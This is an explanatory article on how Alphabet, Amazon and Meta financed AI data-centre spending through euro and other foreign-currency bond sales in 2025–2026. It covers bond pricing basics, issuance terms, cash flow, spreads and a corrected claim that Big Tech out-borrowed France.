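# US Big Tech's euro bonds in 2026: how AI spending came to be financed in Europe

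## How do US tech companies borrow in euros, and why do they need to?

Since 2025 several of the largest US technology companies have sold bonds in euros to help pay for data centres, the buildings full of specialised computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and Amazon were first, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in November 2026. The European Central Bank (ECB) calls these three companies, Microsoft, and the database and cloud company Oracle "hyperscalers", after the very large data centres they operate. Some analysts leave Oracle out of the group, and others add SpaceX.

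The big US tech companies are highly profitable, and for years they could pay for most of their buildings and equipment out of earnings. In 2026 most of them began to spend more than they took in.

### What a bond is

A corporate bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company borrows from many lenders at once and promises to repay a set sum, the principal, on a fixed date, the maturity. Until then, it pays interest each year at a fixed percentage of the principal, called the coupon. For example, if a company issued a five-year bond with a principal of €1bn and a coupon of 3.5%, it would pay its lenders €35m a year for five years and repay the €1bn at the end of the fifth year.

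An investor who wants the money back sooner can sell the bond to someone else. The coupon stays the same whoever holds it, but the price moves, and so does the yield, which is the yearly return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity. At a price of €100 for each €100 of principal, the invented bond yields 3.5%. Now suppose that interest rates rise and similar new bonds yield 4.5%. Nobody will pay €100 for the old one. Its price has to fall until its fixed payments also return 4.5% a year:

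price = 3.5/1.045 + 3.5/1.045² + 3.5/1.045³ + 3.5/1.045⁴ + 103.5/1.045⁵ ≈ €95.61

The new buyer still collects €3.50 a year and gains another €4.39 at maturity. Because the payments are fixed, a higher yield always means a lower price. Longer bonds fall further. The same rise in yields would push a 30-year bond with the same coupon down to about €83.71, and some of the tech companies' euro bonds run for more than 30 years.

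Bankers usually split the yield on a euro corporate bond into two parts. One is the mid-swap rate, the market rate for exchanging fixed interest payments for floating ones over a given number of years. It moves with the general level of interest rates and is the same for every borrower. The other is the spread, the extra yield that investors want from this particular company, for the risk that it will not repay and for the trouble they might have in selling the bond. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the five-year mid-swap rate is 2.6% and the spread is 90 basis points, then

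yield = 2.6% + 0.9% = 3.5%

Investors also quote spreads over German government bonds, and over US Treasuries for dollar bonds. Those reference rates differ from mid-swaps, so a spread means little unless the reference rate is given.

### How a sale runs

A large company can sell a euro bond within a day. It hires a group of banks, which announce the sale in the morning with initial price guidance that is deliberately generous to investors. For the invented €1bn bond, they might suggest a spread of about 120 basis points over mid-swaps. Fund managers, insurers, pension funds and banks send in orders, often with the lowest spread they would accept, and the arranging banks keep a running total of these orders, called the order book.

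Suppose the book reaches €4.5bn by midday. With that much demand the banks can offer less, so they cut the spread to 100 basis points and then to 90, which is called tightening. A few investors drop out at the lower yield, leaving €3.6bn of orders for €1bn of bonds. The cover ratio, orders divided by the amount sold, is 3.6. The total cut of 30 basis points saves the company €3m a year, or €15m over five years. The cover ratio is only a rough guide to demand, because investors who expect to receive less than they order tend to order more than they want.

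At final pricing, the banks add the agreed spread to the current mid-swap rate and fix the coupon and the price. They then divide the bonds among the investors, and trading starts. If the spread narrows to 85 basis points and the mid-swap rate does not move, the price rises to about €100.23 and the first buyers have a small profit. If the spread widens instead, they have a loss.

The company may already have bonds of similar maturity in the market. If those yield 3.42% on the day, the new bond's 3.5% includes a new-issue concession of 8 basis points, the extra yield the company pays to get investors to buy the new bonds rather than its old ones.

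Bond sales usually have several parts, or tranches, each with its own maturity and interest rate, because an insurer with pensions to pay in 30 years wants something different from a fund that may need its money in four. In May 2026 Alphabet offered six tranches. According to MT Newswires' *Alphabet Opens Euro Bond Sale as AI Investment Drives Funding Needs* (2026), the banks first marketed the longest, due in 2063, at roughly 205 basis points over mid-swaps. Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Alphabet, reports in *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026) that the shortest notes, due in 2030, carry a coupon of 3.2%, and the longest carry 4.8%.

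### Some terms of the market

A Yankee bond is a dollar bond that a foreign company sells in the United States. A reverse Yankee bond is one that a US company sells abroad in a foreign currency, here usually the euro. If the company needs dollars, it can swap the euros for them and agree to swap back at maturity, with each side paying interest to the other in the meantime. The cost of the swap depends mainly on the gap between euro and dollar interest rates. It also includes a market premium or discount, called the cross-currency basis, which can make borrowing in euros a little cheaper or more expensive than the interest rates alone would make it.

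Rating agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. On the S&P and Fitch scale, BBB- or better counts as investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, also called junk. Many funds have rules against buying junk.

Gross issuance is the value of all bonds sold in a period, and net issuance subtracts the bonds repaid in that period. The Dutch bank ING (2026) expected companies to sell €485bn of bonds in Europe in 2026. About €304bn of older bonds were due for repayment, which left net issuance of around €180bn, much the same as in 2025. A company that sells €1bn of bonds to repay €1bn of old ones takes no additional money from investors overall. Assessing crowding out, where one borrower's demand for money raises costs or reduces access for others, therefore requires both figures.

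### Spending has outgrown cash flow

AI data centres are unusually expensive. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41bn. Roughly two thirds of the cost of a typical campus is computing equipment, and the rest is property and power supply.

Companies book such purchases as capital spending and pay for them first from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after its day-to-day costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. If it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

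Van Nieuwerburgh's figures show the five hyperscalers' capital spending rising from about $97bn in 2020 to more than $400bn in 2025. They project that it would pass $800bn in 2026 and exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Other estimates for 2026 are somewhat lower. *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars*, a June report for Reuters by Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss, cites an estimate of about $725bn from the French bank BNP Paribas. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the companies' own plans at the end of October and found a total of $720bn to $740bn for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. That total excludes Oracle, so BNP Paribas's estimate now looks low for all five. Moody's thought spending across the sector could reach $785bn in 2026 and approach $1tn in 2027, according to Benzinga (2026).

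Operating cash flow has also grown quickly, but more slowly than capital spending. Bank of America expected the five companies to generate $577bn from operations in 2025, up from $378bn in 2023 (Fortune, 2025). The research institute Epoch AI, cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), found that operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital spending by about 70%. If cash flow grew another 23% from Bank of America's figure, it would reach about $710bn in 2026, around $90bn short of the $800bn in spending. This is a rough estimate that combines two separate forecasts.

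Amazon was early to reach the point where capital spending uses up its operating cash flow. For the quarter that ended in March, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $26.0bn and purchases of property and equipment of $43.2bn, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, so free cash flow was about -$17.2bn. Amazon pays many of its suppliers for the Christmas season in that quarter, which lowers the figure, and it was also negative in the March quarter of 2025, at about -$7.2bn. Free cash flow over 12 months avoids this seasonal effect, and it fell from $25.9bn in the year to March 2025 to $1.2bn in the year to March 2026. In the year to September 2026 it was -$42.4bn, even though operating cash flow had grown by 29% (Amazon, 2026).

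Alphabet and Meta had joined it by then. The table shows the quarter from July to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Most of the quarterly numbers come from a comparison by the Chinese business reporter 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Amazon's purchases are from Moltzen (2026), *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, and the plans for the full year are from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Capital spending in the quarter | Free cash flow in the quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
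|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.3 | -33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | -9.1 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | -2.1 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 (with finance leases) | +18.6 | 170 |

The four companies' combined free cash flow was about -$26bn, although each calculates the measure differently. Some of the figures also partly reflect events specific to the quarter. Alphabet paid a $5.2bn European Union fine and built up stocks of its AI chips, which it has begun to sell to others. Microsoft spent less than the roughly $50bn it had planned because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. The change at Meta is clearer, as its free cash flow was about $10.6bn in the same quarter a year earlier. Oracle's free cash flow was -$23.7bn in its 2026 financial year, which ended in May.

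In Epoch AI's model, the group as a whole fell below zero around the third quarter of 2026, which is about when it did. Alphabet was due to follow in early 2027 and Meta in the second half of that year, but both had a negative quarter sooner than the trend implied.

### Why borrow with money in the bank?

The companies are borrowing even though they have large cash reserves. At the end of March Amazon held $143bn in cash and securities it could readily sell. Meta held $82.45bn at the end of September, according to 金融界's *美科技巨头集体举债* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. But Meta plans to spend around $140bn on capital projects in 2026, and its reserve alone would cover only about seven months of that spending.

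Tech companies still pay for most of their data centres with cash from their own operations. In the third quarter, operating cash flow covered about 94% of Meta's capital spending, 82% of Alphabet's and 55% of Amazon's. Bonds fill the gap, and they suit the purpose fairly well. A data centre costs a great deal before it opens, and a long-term loan spreads that cost over the years in which it earns income. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), bond markets had been the hyperscalers' main source of outside finance, and most of their bonds had maturities of more than five years.

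Some of the borrowing was a choice, at least at first. In December 2025 Bank of America's analysts still thought that the five companies could pay for their near-term capital spending in cash and were borrowing for flexibility and a better cost of capital. ING made a similar case in July 2026. Companies such as Alphabet and Amazon had little debt for their size and could borrow more without losing their current credit ratings. Demand for AI services exceeded supply, so a company that borrowed could build sooner and take customers from slower rivals. Investors were willing to lend, and there was an advantage in borrowing from them before other companies did. ING also expected the companies to want money for share buybacks, but this has mattered little so far because buybacks had almost stopped by July.

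After the third quarter, the borrowing looks less optional, unless the companies are prepared to build less or sell more shares. S&P expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, as a group, to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) summarises a November paper in which economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that data centre builders were relying more on debt as their investment came close to their operating cash flow. The chipmakers that supply them were still paying for their own expansion.

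The five companies' bond sales have grown to match. The data firm Dealogic counted about $150bn in total from 2020 to 2024, about $108bn in 2025 and $159bn in the first five months of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More Than In the Last* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for 2025, $121bn. BNP Paribas forecast $250bn for 2026. Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss reported in June that companies such as Amazon and Alphabet had sold $60bn of bonds in several currencies within 12 months, to reach more investors and to avoid flooding the dollar market.

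### How much the five owe

The most widely repeated figure in 2026 was $350bn, from data that Bloomberg published on 10 July. Many European readers will have seen it in The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn*, which appeared the same day. The article is inconsistent about what the figure measures. The headline and opening lines say the five companies have doubled their debt to a total of $350bn, but further down the article says they have "piled on" about $350bn, which would make it the increase.

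The $350bn is the increase in the companies' debt, not the total. Three other summaries of the Bloomberg report agree that the companies added about that much: Business Report's *Tech giants are piling on debt to fund AI expansion*, PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Down on AI Infrastructure* and an article on the technology site Techstrong.it. The companies' own figures support this. Amazon's accounts show long-term debt of $119.1bn at the end of March, up from $65.6bn three months earlier, and Alphabet's finance chief has put its outstanding debt at $100bn. If $350bn were the total, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would owe only about $131bn between them, which seems too low given that Oracle alone raised $43bn of debt in its last financial year.

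The bond sales also fit an increase of $350bn much better than a doubling to $350bn, which would mean that the five companies had added only $175bn in five years. Dealogic's counts since 2020 come to about $417bn gross, so the companies would have had to repay some $240bn to keep net borrowing to $175bn. That seems unlikely given accounts like Amazon's, which show $5bn of long-term debt repayments in the year to March. If the debt did double by rising $350bn, the total by mid-2026 was roughly $700bn.

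Broader counts give much larger totals. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei estimated that the five had another $1.65tn of obligations outside their balance sheets, eight times as much as four years earlier, as Semafor's *Concerns grow over AI giants’ hidden debts* (2026) reported. Nikkei compared this with about $1.35tn that the companies officially report, according to Benzinga's *Big Tech's Off-Balance-Sheet AI Debt Reportedly Tops $1.65 Trillion* (2026). The $1.35tn is nearly double the total that Bloomberg's data imply, so it probably includes more than bonds and loans. Leases are one likely reason for the difference. Amazon, for example, had $90.8bn of long-term lease liabilities in March, on top of its long-term debt.

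The five companies can easily afford the interest for now. They paid about $10bn in 2025, more than double the 2019 figure but less than 2% of the operating cash flow that Bank of America expected for the year. Their interest costs will be higher in 2026. At an average rate of 4%, the $159bn of bonds sold by the end of May would add about $6.4bn a year if none of them replaced older debt. Amazon's interest expense rose from $541m in the first quarter of 2025 to $800m in the first quarter of 2026.

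## Which companies have sold euro bonds, and on what terms?

Three of the five hyperscalers have sold euro bonds since the AI spending boom began. Alphabet was the first, in April 2025, and has sold more on three occasions since. Amazon made one very large sale in March 2026, and Meta sold its first euro bonds on 4 November 2026. The six sales raised €51.75bn, €13.25bn of it in 2025 and €38.5bn in 2026.

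| Date | Company | Amount | Tranches | Maturities | Interest | Orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Alphabet | €6.75bn | 5 | 2029–2054 | coupons 2.5%–4.0% | €31.5bn at peak | 4.7 |
| November 2025 | Alphabet | €6.5bn | 6 | 2028–2064 | coupons 2.375%–4.375% | n/a | n/a |
| 11 March 2026 | Amazon | €14.5bn | 8 | n/a | n/a | about €28bn | 1.9 |
| May 2026 | Alphabet | €9bn | 6 | 2030–2063 | coupons 3.2%–4.8% | n/a | n/a |
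| 2 November 2026 | Alphabet | €6bn | 7 | 2028–2045 | yield 4.894% on the 2039 notes | over €17.1bn | 2.9 |
| 4 November 2026 | Meta | €9bn | 6 | 2031–2065 | coupons 4.3%–6.4% | €53bn | 5.9 |

Alphabet's coupon rates are from its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when the May sale closed. The filing also lists the 2025 notes that trade on Nasdaq. The 2025 amounts are from Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026), and the peak orders for the first sale are from GlobalCapital's *Alphabet raises €6.75bn after searching euro market for first time*.

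The tranche and order figures in Amazon's row come from subtracting the dollar part of its bond sale from the total. IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) reports 19 tranches and $158bn of orders for the dollar and euro parts combined. Treasury & Risk's *Amazon issuing nearly 50 billion in bonds* (2026) reports 11 tranches and about $126bn of orders for the dollar part alone. The difference is eight euro tranches and about $32bn of orders, or roughly €28bn. The estimate is rough because order books change during a sale and the two counts may come from different hours.

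### Who had joined by July 2026

Of the five hyperscalers, only Alphabet and Amazon had sold euro bonds in the recent wave by July, and Meta followed four months later. The Next Web's July article on Big Tech's debt gave the impression that all five had already done so.

The wave was also more than a year old by that summer, since Alphabet made its €6.75bn euro debut in April 2025. TNW's *Three months after raising $30bn, Alphabet taps the euro market again* (May 2026) wrongly dates that debut to February 2026, when Alphabet borrowed heavily, but in dollars, sterling and Swiss francs.

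Amazon sold €14.5bn of euro bonds in the first quarter of 2026, only €1.25bn more than the €13.25bn Alphabet sold in 2025. Shreena Dasani, a trader at the asset manager Neuberger Berman, told Morningstar that the five largest technology companies had issued more investment-grade euro debt in that quarter than in all previous years combined. That is true only if the whole group had sold less than €1.25bn of euro bonds before 2025, which is doubtful.

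Microsoft issued euro bonds before the AI boom that still trade, and ECB economists include them when calculating the hyperscalers' average spread. But Microsoft's new borrowing in autumn 2026 was in dollars, and so was Oracle's. In Marketplace's *Why big tech is raising money in euros* (2026), Randy Vogel, head of fixed income at Wilmington Trust, puts the two sales at $25bn and $10bn. Neither company appears to have sold euro bonds in the weeks after Meta did.

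Amazon does not appear to have returned to the euro market either. On 3 November, 金融界's *Alphabet申请发行最多60亿欧元票据，Meta考虑发债至少200亿美元* (2026) still put Amazon's 2026 euro borrowing at €14.5bn, the record for any company in a calendar year. Alphabet was about to break that record, with May and November sales totalling €15bn.

### Amazon's sale in March

Amazon sold €14.5bn of bonds in the largest corporate bond sale ever in euros. This was part of a $53.8bn bond sale, the largest by any company in any market. Verizon, a US telephone company, set the previous record of $49bn in 2013.

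A war in the Middle East had pushed oil prices up by 30% and closed the US market for new bonds the day before Amazon's sale. Amazon's banks announced the dollar and euro parts at about 7:30 on a Tuesday morning in New York, which was too late to price the euro bonds that day. European investors had to wait until Wednesday, and Amazon risked the market turning against it overnight. One of the bankers told IFR that the banks wanted the dollar sale to set the tone. In calmer conditions a month earlier, Alphabet had started with sterling and Swiss francs and added dollars when the US market opened.

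The euro part of Amazon's bond sale had a much lower cover ratio than the dollar part, about 1.9 against 3.4. European investors still ordered nearly twice as many bonds as Amazon was selling, even though the timing was bad and the market had never handled a sale that large.

Some of the money was for things other than data centres. Amazon planned to spend $200bn on capital projects in 2026, and it also needed up to $50bn for a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Alphabet planned to use the proceeds of its May sale for general corporate purposes, which could include refinancing older debt, according to MT Newswires.

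### Alphabet's and Meta's €9bn sales compared

Alphabet and Meta each sold €9bn of bonds in six tranches, Alphabet in May and Meta in November. Alphabet's figures below are from its filing. Meta's are from *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026), which took them from Meta's filings.

| Alphabet notes, May 2026 | Amount | Coupon | Meta notes, November 2026 | Amount | Coupon |
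|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | €1.5bn | 3.200% | 2031 | €1.75bn | 4.300% |
| 2032 | €1.75bn | 3.450% | 2033 | €1.25bn | 4.650% |
| 2034 | €1.5bn | 3.625% | 2035 | €1.0bn | 4.900% |
| 2039 | €1.75bn | 4.100% | 2038 | €1.75bn | 5.400% |
| 2045 | €1.25bn | 4.500% | 2044 | €1.75bn | 6.050% |
| 2063 | €1.25bn | 4.800% | 2065 | €1.5bn | 6.400% |

The average coupon, weighted by tranche size, is about 3.9% for Alphabet and 5.3% for Meta. Alphabet owes about €351m of interest a year on its €9bn, and Meta owes about €479m. Some of the difference in coupons comes from maturity, which averages about 15 years for Meta's bonds and between 13 and 14 for Alphabet's. Most of it arose because borrowing in euros became more expensive for all the hyperscalers between May and November, and because investors wanted a higher return from Meta than from Alphabet.

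By Rijo's calculation, Meta will pay about €7.8bn in interest if all the bonds run to maturity, nearly half of it to holders of the 2065 notes. The upfront costs were small by comparison. Meta sold all six tranches slightly below face value and paid its banks €19.5m, which left it with about €8.96bn.

### How much more did Alphabet have to pay?

Alphabet has sold euro bonds of similar maturity several times, so its bonds are the best guide to how terms have changed. The table compares them, with Meta's in the last column. The figures for the 2025 and May 2026 bonds are coupons, which are normally very close to the yield at which a company first sells a bond. The November figures are yields.

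| Maturity | Alphabet, 2025 | Alphabet, May 2026 | Alphabet, November 2026 | Meta, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2038–39 | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.894% | 5.426% |
| 2044–45 | 3.875%–4.0% | 4.5% | about 5.3% | about 6.05% |
| 2063–65 | 4.375% | 4.8% | none sold | about 6.44% |

Two of the November yields for 2038–39 are from Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*. Alphabet's 5.3% for 2045 is an estimate. Ehsan gives the spread on those notes as 185 basis points over mid-swaps, and Meta's 2044 notes, with a yield of about 6.05% and a spread of 263 basis points, imply a mid-swap rate of about 3.42%:

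3.42% + 1.85% ≈ 5.3%

For bonds due in about 2039 or 2045, Alphabet's interest rate was roughly 0.8 percentage points higher in November than in May, which adds about €8m a year on every €1bn borrowed. The November rate was 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than the rate on the bonds it sold in 2025.

Only part of this is about Alphabet. Mid-swap rates rose as well as Alphabet's spread, and the May sale offers a way to estimate how much each contributed. Alphabet's banks first marketed the 2063 notes at roughly 205 basis points over mid-swaps, and the final spread was probably no higher. With a coupon of 4.8%, that puts the mid-swap rate for such a long bond at 2.75% or more in May. Meta's 2065 notes imply a rate of about 3.1% in November:

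6.44% − 3.33% ≈ 3.1%

On these figures, general long-term interest rates rose by at most about 0.35 points. If rates for bonds due in 2045 rose by a similar amount, at least 0.4 points of Alphabet's 0.8-point increase came from a wider spread. This is a rough calculation, but press reports from the day of the November sale support it. 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, cites a person familiar with the deal who expected every tranche to carry a wider spread than in May. The spreads on Alphabet's existing euro bonds had widened by up to 0.6 points since they began trading. The report attributes this to worries about the pace of AI spending, which had set off a sell-off in credit markets.

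Buyers of Alphabet's earlier bonds have lost money on paper. If the 4.5% notes due in 2045 yielded 5.3% in November, their price was about €90 per €100 of principal.

Alphabet sold nothing longer than 19 years in November, although its two previous sales had included notes of about 37 to 39 years. The longest tranche in November drew most of the demand, so investors would probably have bought something longer. Alphabet may have preferred to wait because very long bonds had become expensive to issue. Two days later, Meta paid 333 basis points over mid-swaps on its 2065 notes.

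### The ECB's measure of hyperscaler spreads

Alphabet's bonds alone cannot show whether investors had become warier of all companies or only of hyperscalers. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), an article on the ECB's blog, compares hyperscalers with other companies using asset swap spreads, which measure the extra yield over swap rates on bonds that already trade. It sets the average spread on the euro bonds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in a Bloomberg index against the spreads of other non-financial companies rated from AA down to BBB.

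Up to 20 August 2026, the hyperscalers' average spread rose slightly while the other companies' spreads stayed stable. The increases coincided with news of higher AI spending and further bond sales. This suggests that investors were reacting to the hyperscalers in particular.

The average is an imperfect measure. Long bonds normally have wider spreads than short ones, and Amazon and Alphabet were adding many long bonds to the index. That alone could raise the average, even if investors thought no single bond had become riskier. Duquerroy and colleagues acknowledge this effect among long bonds, but they found that investors wanted a higher premium at every range of maturities, so it cannot explain the whole increase. Microsoft's bonds probably hold the average down, because the company has a higher credit rating than Alphabet or Amazon and has not been adding to its euro debt. The data also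 end in August, before the autumn sell-off and both November sales.

Demand followed a similar course. According to the ECB's economists, cover ratios on hyperscalers' euro bonds were strong until the middle of 2026 and then began to fall. They thought this was probably a return to normal, as investors realised that many more long bonds were coming and wanted better terms for them. The individual sales fit that account only loosely. Amazon's cover ratio was already low in March, though its sale was also the largest, which lowers the ratio. Alphabet's fell from 4.7 at the peak of its first sale to 2.9 in November 2026, but Meta's sale after that had a ratio of 5.9.

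### Why did Meta get record orders and still pay more?

Investors placed orders for €53bn of Meta's bonds, more than for any earlier corporate bond in Europe. According to *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026), the previous record was €31bn, for the brewer AB InBev in 2016. Orders for Alphabet's first euro sale briefly reached €31.5bn, so the record presumably counts orders at a later stage of the sale.

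Although many investors were willing to lend to Meta, Bloomberg calculated that it paid about 1.4 times the spread that Alphabet had paid on similar bonds two days earlier. Meta's spread was 263 basis points over mid-swaps on its €1.75bn of 2044 notes, compared with 185 on Alphabet's 2045 notes. The difference costs Meta about €14m a year on that tranche.

High spreads were a large part of why Meta's bonds drew such high orders. Its banks opened the sale at about 140 basis points over mid-swaps for the shortest notes and 370 for the longest. Those terms were generous for a company rated in the AA range, and 정 cites Bloomberg's view that the yields were hard to pass up even for investors cautious about AI. The orders allowed the banks to cut both spreads by 37 basis points, to 103 and 333. Even after the cuts, every Meta tranche with a matching Alphabet bond paid 1.39 to 1.50 times that bond's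 spread.

The ratio of their spreads overstates the difference in the two companies' borrowing costs. Both pay the same mid-swap rate plus a spread, so Meta's total yields were only 1.07 to 1.14 times Alphabet's, as Ehsan points out, a gap of 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points.

Investors had reasons to see Meta as the riskier borrower. S&P rates Meta AA-, two steps below Alphabet's AA+, and on 30 October it changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. Moody's rates them one step apart. Meta's free cash flow had just turned negative. The gap between the two companies' spreads was wider for bonds due in the 2040s than in the late 2030s. Ehsan takes this as a sign that lenders charge most for the years in which the returns on AI are hardest to predict.

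Meta was also raising money from shareholders. It had priced $25bn of new common shares and $12.5bn of preferred shares the week before, and it planned to sell up to $60bn more over time, according to 金融界. New share capital makes bonds safer because shareholders take losses before bondholders do, so without it Meta might have had to pay bondholders more.

Meta was also new to these investors. 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026) describes the sale as the company's first outside its home market, so European funds that invest only in euro bonds could not have owned any Meta debt. Alphabet had already sold €22.25bn of euro bonds before November. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company, and some may have been close to their limit for Alphabet. Being new probably helped Meta, but it does not guarantee a large order book. Amazon was also selling euro bonds for the first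 time, and its cover ratio was the lowest of the four for which there are figures.

Meta received orders for almost six times the bonds on offer, so it could perhaps have cut its spreads further or sold more, though order books tend to overstate demand. Alphabet paid a much lower spread with half as many orders relative to the bonds on offer, so orders are a poor guide to how cheaply a company can borrow.

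### Bonds in other currencies

Alphabet has borrowed in several currencies besides the euro. In February 2026 it raised the equivalent of $31.5bn in dollars, sterling and Swiss francs, including £5.5bn and CHF 3.055bn. These were its first sterling and Swiss franc bonds, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). The sterling sale included a 100-year bond, due in 2126, with a coupon of 6.125%. It is the first bond of that length from a technology company since Motorola sold one in 1997. The Swiss bonds carry coupons of only 0.427% to 1.8675%, but Swiss interest rates are very low, so these coupons are little evidence that borrowing in francs was cheap for Alphabet.

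More sales followed, and Alphabet had borrowed in six foreign currencies by the end of August:

- In May it sold C$8.5bn of bonds in Canadian dollars alongside the euro sale. The SEC filing puts the total at C$9.5bn, but its four tranches add up to C$8.5bn, which is also the figure from its lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb.
- Later in May it raised ¥576.9bn, or somewhat less than $4bn, in Japan, as Alphabet (2026) told the SEC.
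- In August it sold A$5.5bn of bonds in Australian dollars, with fixed coupons of up to 6.9%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

In the first nine months of 2026 Alphabet issued $45bn of dollar bonds and $35.8bn in other currencies, so about 44% of its new bonds were not in dollars. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) summarises these figures from Alphabet's latest quarterly accounts. The May euro sale made up less than a third of the non-dollar total. In November, about ten days after its latest euro sale, Alphabet also sold bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026).

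Amazon has also sold Swiss franc bonds, with maturities of 3 to 25 years. Morningstar puts Alphabet's and Amazon's combined franc bonds for the first half of 2026 at CHF 6.26bn. Subtracting Alphabet's CHF 3.055bn leaves about CHF 3.2bn for Amazon. Sven Wagner, a bond manager at the Swiss fund company Swisscanto, said Amazon paid about the same spreads in francs as in euros, and clearly more than in dollars.

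### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for this borrowing range from €17.5bn to $60bn, but most are compatible because they cover different currencies, dates and companies.

The ECB's figure is the easiest to match. Duquerroy and colleagues put the hyperscalers' outstanding euro bonds at around €40bn in August 2026. Alphabet and Amazon had by then sold €36.75bn since April 2025, and none of Alphabet's notes were due before 2028. The other €3bn or so is probably Microsoft's older bonds and rounding. The two November sales added €15bn, bringing the total to about €55bn by the end of that month. This total covers all the hyperscalers' outstanding euro bonds, whereas the €51.75bn at the start of this section covers what three companies have sold since 2025.

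*Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout* (2026), by Apollo, a large US investment firm, puts the amount hyperscalers raised in European currencies in 2026 at $48bn. That total therefore includes sterling and Swiss francs and excludes 2025. Before November, euro sales in 2026 came to €23.5bn, or about $27bn. Sterling bonds worth about $7.5bn and Swiss franc bonds worth about $8bn bring the total to roughly $43bn. Alphabet's November sale raises it to between $49bn and $50bn, and Meta's to about $60bn. Apollo's figure is closest to the total after Alphabet's sale but before Meta's, though exchange-rate differences could move it by a billion or two.

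Apollo also calculates that $48bn is more than triple the 2025 total, which would put it below $16bn. Alphabet's two euro bond sales in 2025 were worth about $15bn, so they made up nearly all of the hyperscalers' borrowing in European currencies that year.

The $60bn that Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss reported in June covers 12 months and currencies besides the euro. That period includes Alphabet's second euro sale of 2025 and the euro, sterling, Swiss franc, Canadian dollar and yen bonds from the first half of 2026. At rough exchange rates, those sales by Alphabet and Amazon add up to almost exactly $60bn. Reuters has also reported $39.3bn of technology issuance, but that figure is in dollars and covers a whole sector, so it need not match a total for the hyperscalers alone.

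Morningstar's total of €17.5bn for the euro bonds that Alphabet and Amazon issued in the first half of 2026 is harder to explain, because Amazon's March sale and Alphabet's May sale add up to €23.5bn and both closed well before the end of June. Morningstar's own article gives Amazon's sale as €14.5bn, which would leave only €3bn for Alphabet, but Alphabet's SEC filing puts its sale at €9bn. Morningstar's count of 25 tranches in euros and Swiss francs looks right, since there were 14 in euros and five in Alphabet's franc sale, which leaves a plausible six for Amazon in francs. The mistake therefore seems to be in the amounts, and €23.5bn is the better figure.

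## Did Big Tech borrow more than France?

Big Tech did not borrow more than France. The French state planned to sell €310bn of medium- and long-term bonds in 2026, about eight times the €38.5bn that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold in euros by the end of November. The comparison with France comes from a forecast by the US bank Morgan Stanley about borrowing by companies, not governments, and it covered all US companies, not only the technology giants. News sites left out both details as they repeated the forecast.

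### How the claim changed

On 2 June 2026, Reuters' *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets* reported that Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to borrow around €50bn in euros that year, which could help US companies overtake French companies as the euro zone's biggest source of corporate debt. The US total includes every US company that sells bonds in euros, and the €50bn was only Big Tech's part of it.

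Invezz's *Big Tech taps global bond markets as AI infrastructure costs surge*, an early retelling, still said that US companies in general could become the largest source. In July, The Next Web claimed instead that €50bn would make US Big Tech alone the largest source of corporate debt in the eurozone, ahead of France. Its subheading shortened this to "on track to out-borrow France". The article credits another news site, TechFundingNews, for the forecast, so the change from US companies to Big Tech may have happened there.

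Most of the US borrowing came from companies other than Alphabet and Amazon. US companies outside the financial sector had raised more than €60bn in euros by the start of June, according to Reuters. Alphabet and Amazon accounted for €23.5bn of it, or a little under 40%.

The second change was leaving out the word "corporate". A country's borrowing usually means its government's, so a reader who sees that Big Tech will out-borrow France will think of the French state. The Next Web mentions corporate debt further down, but many readers will have seen only the subheading. Reuters had also been more cautious, reporting that the hyperscalers' bonds "could help" the US move ahead.

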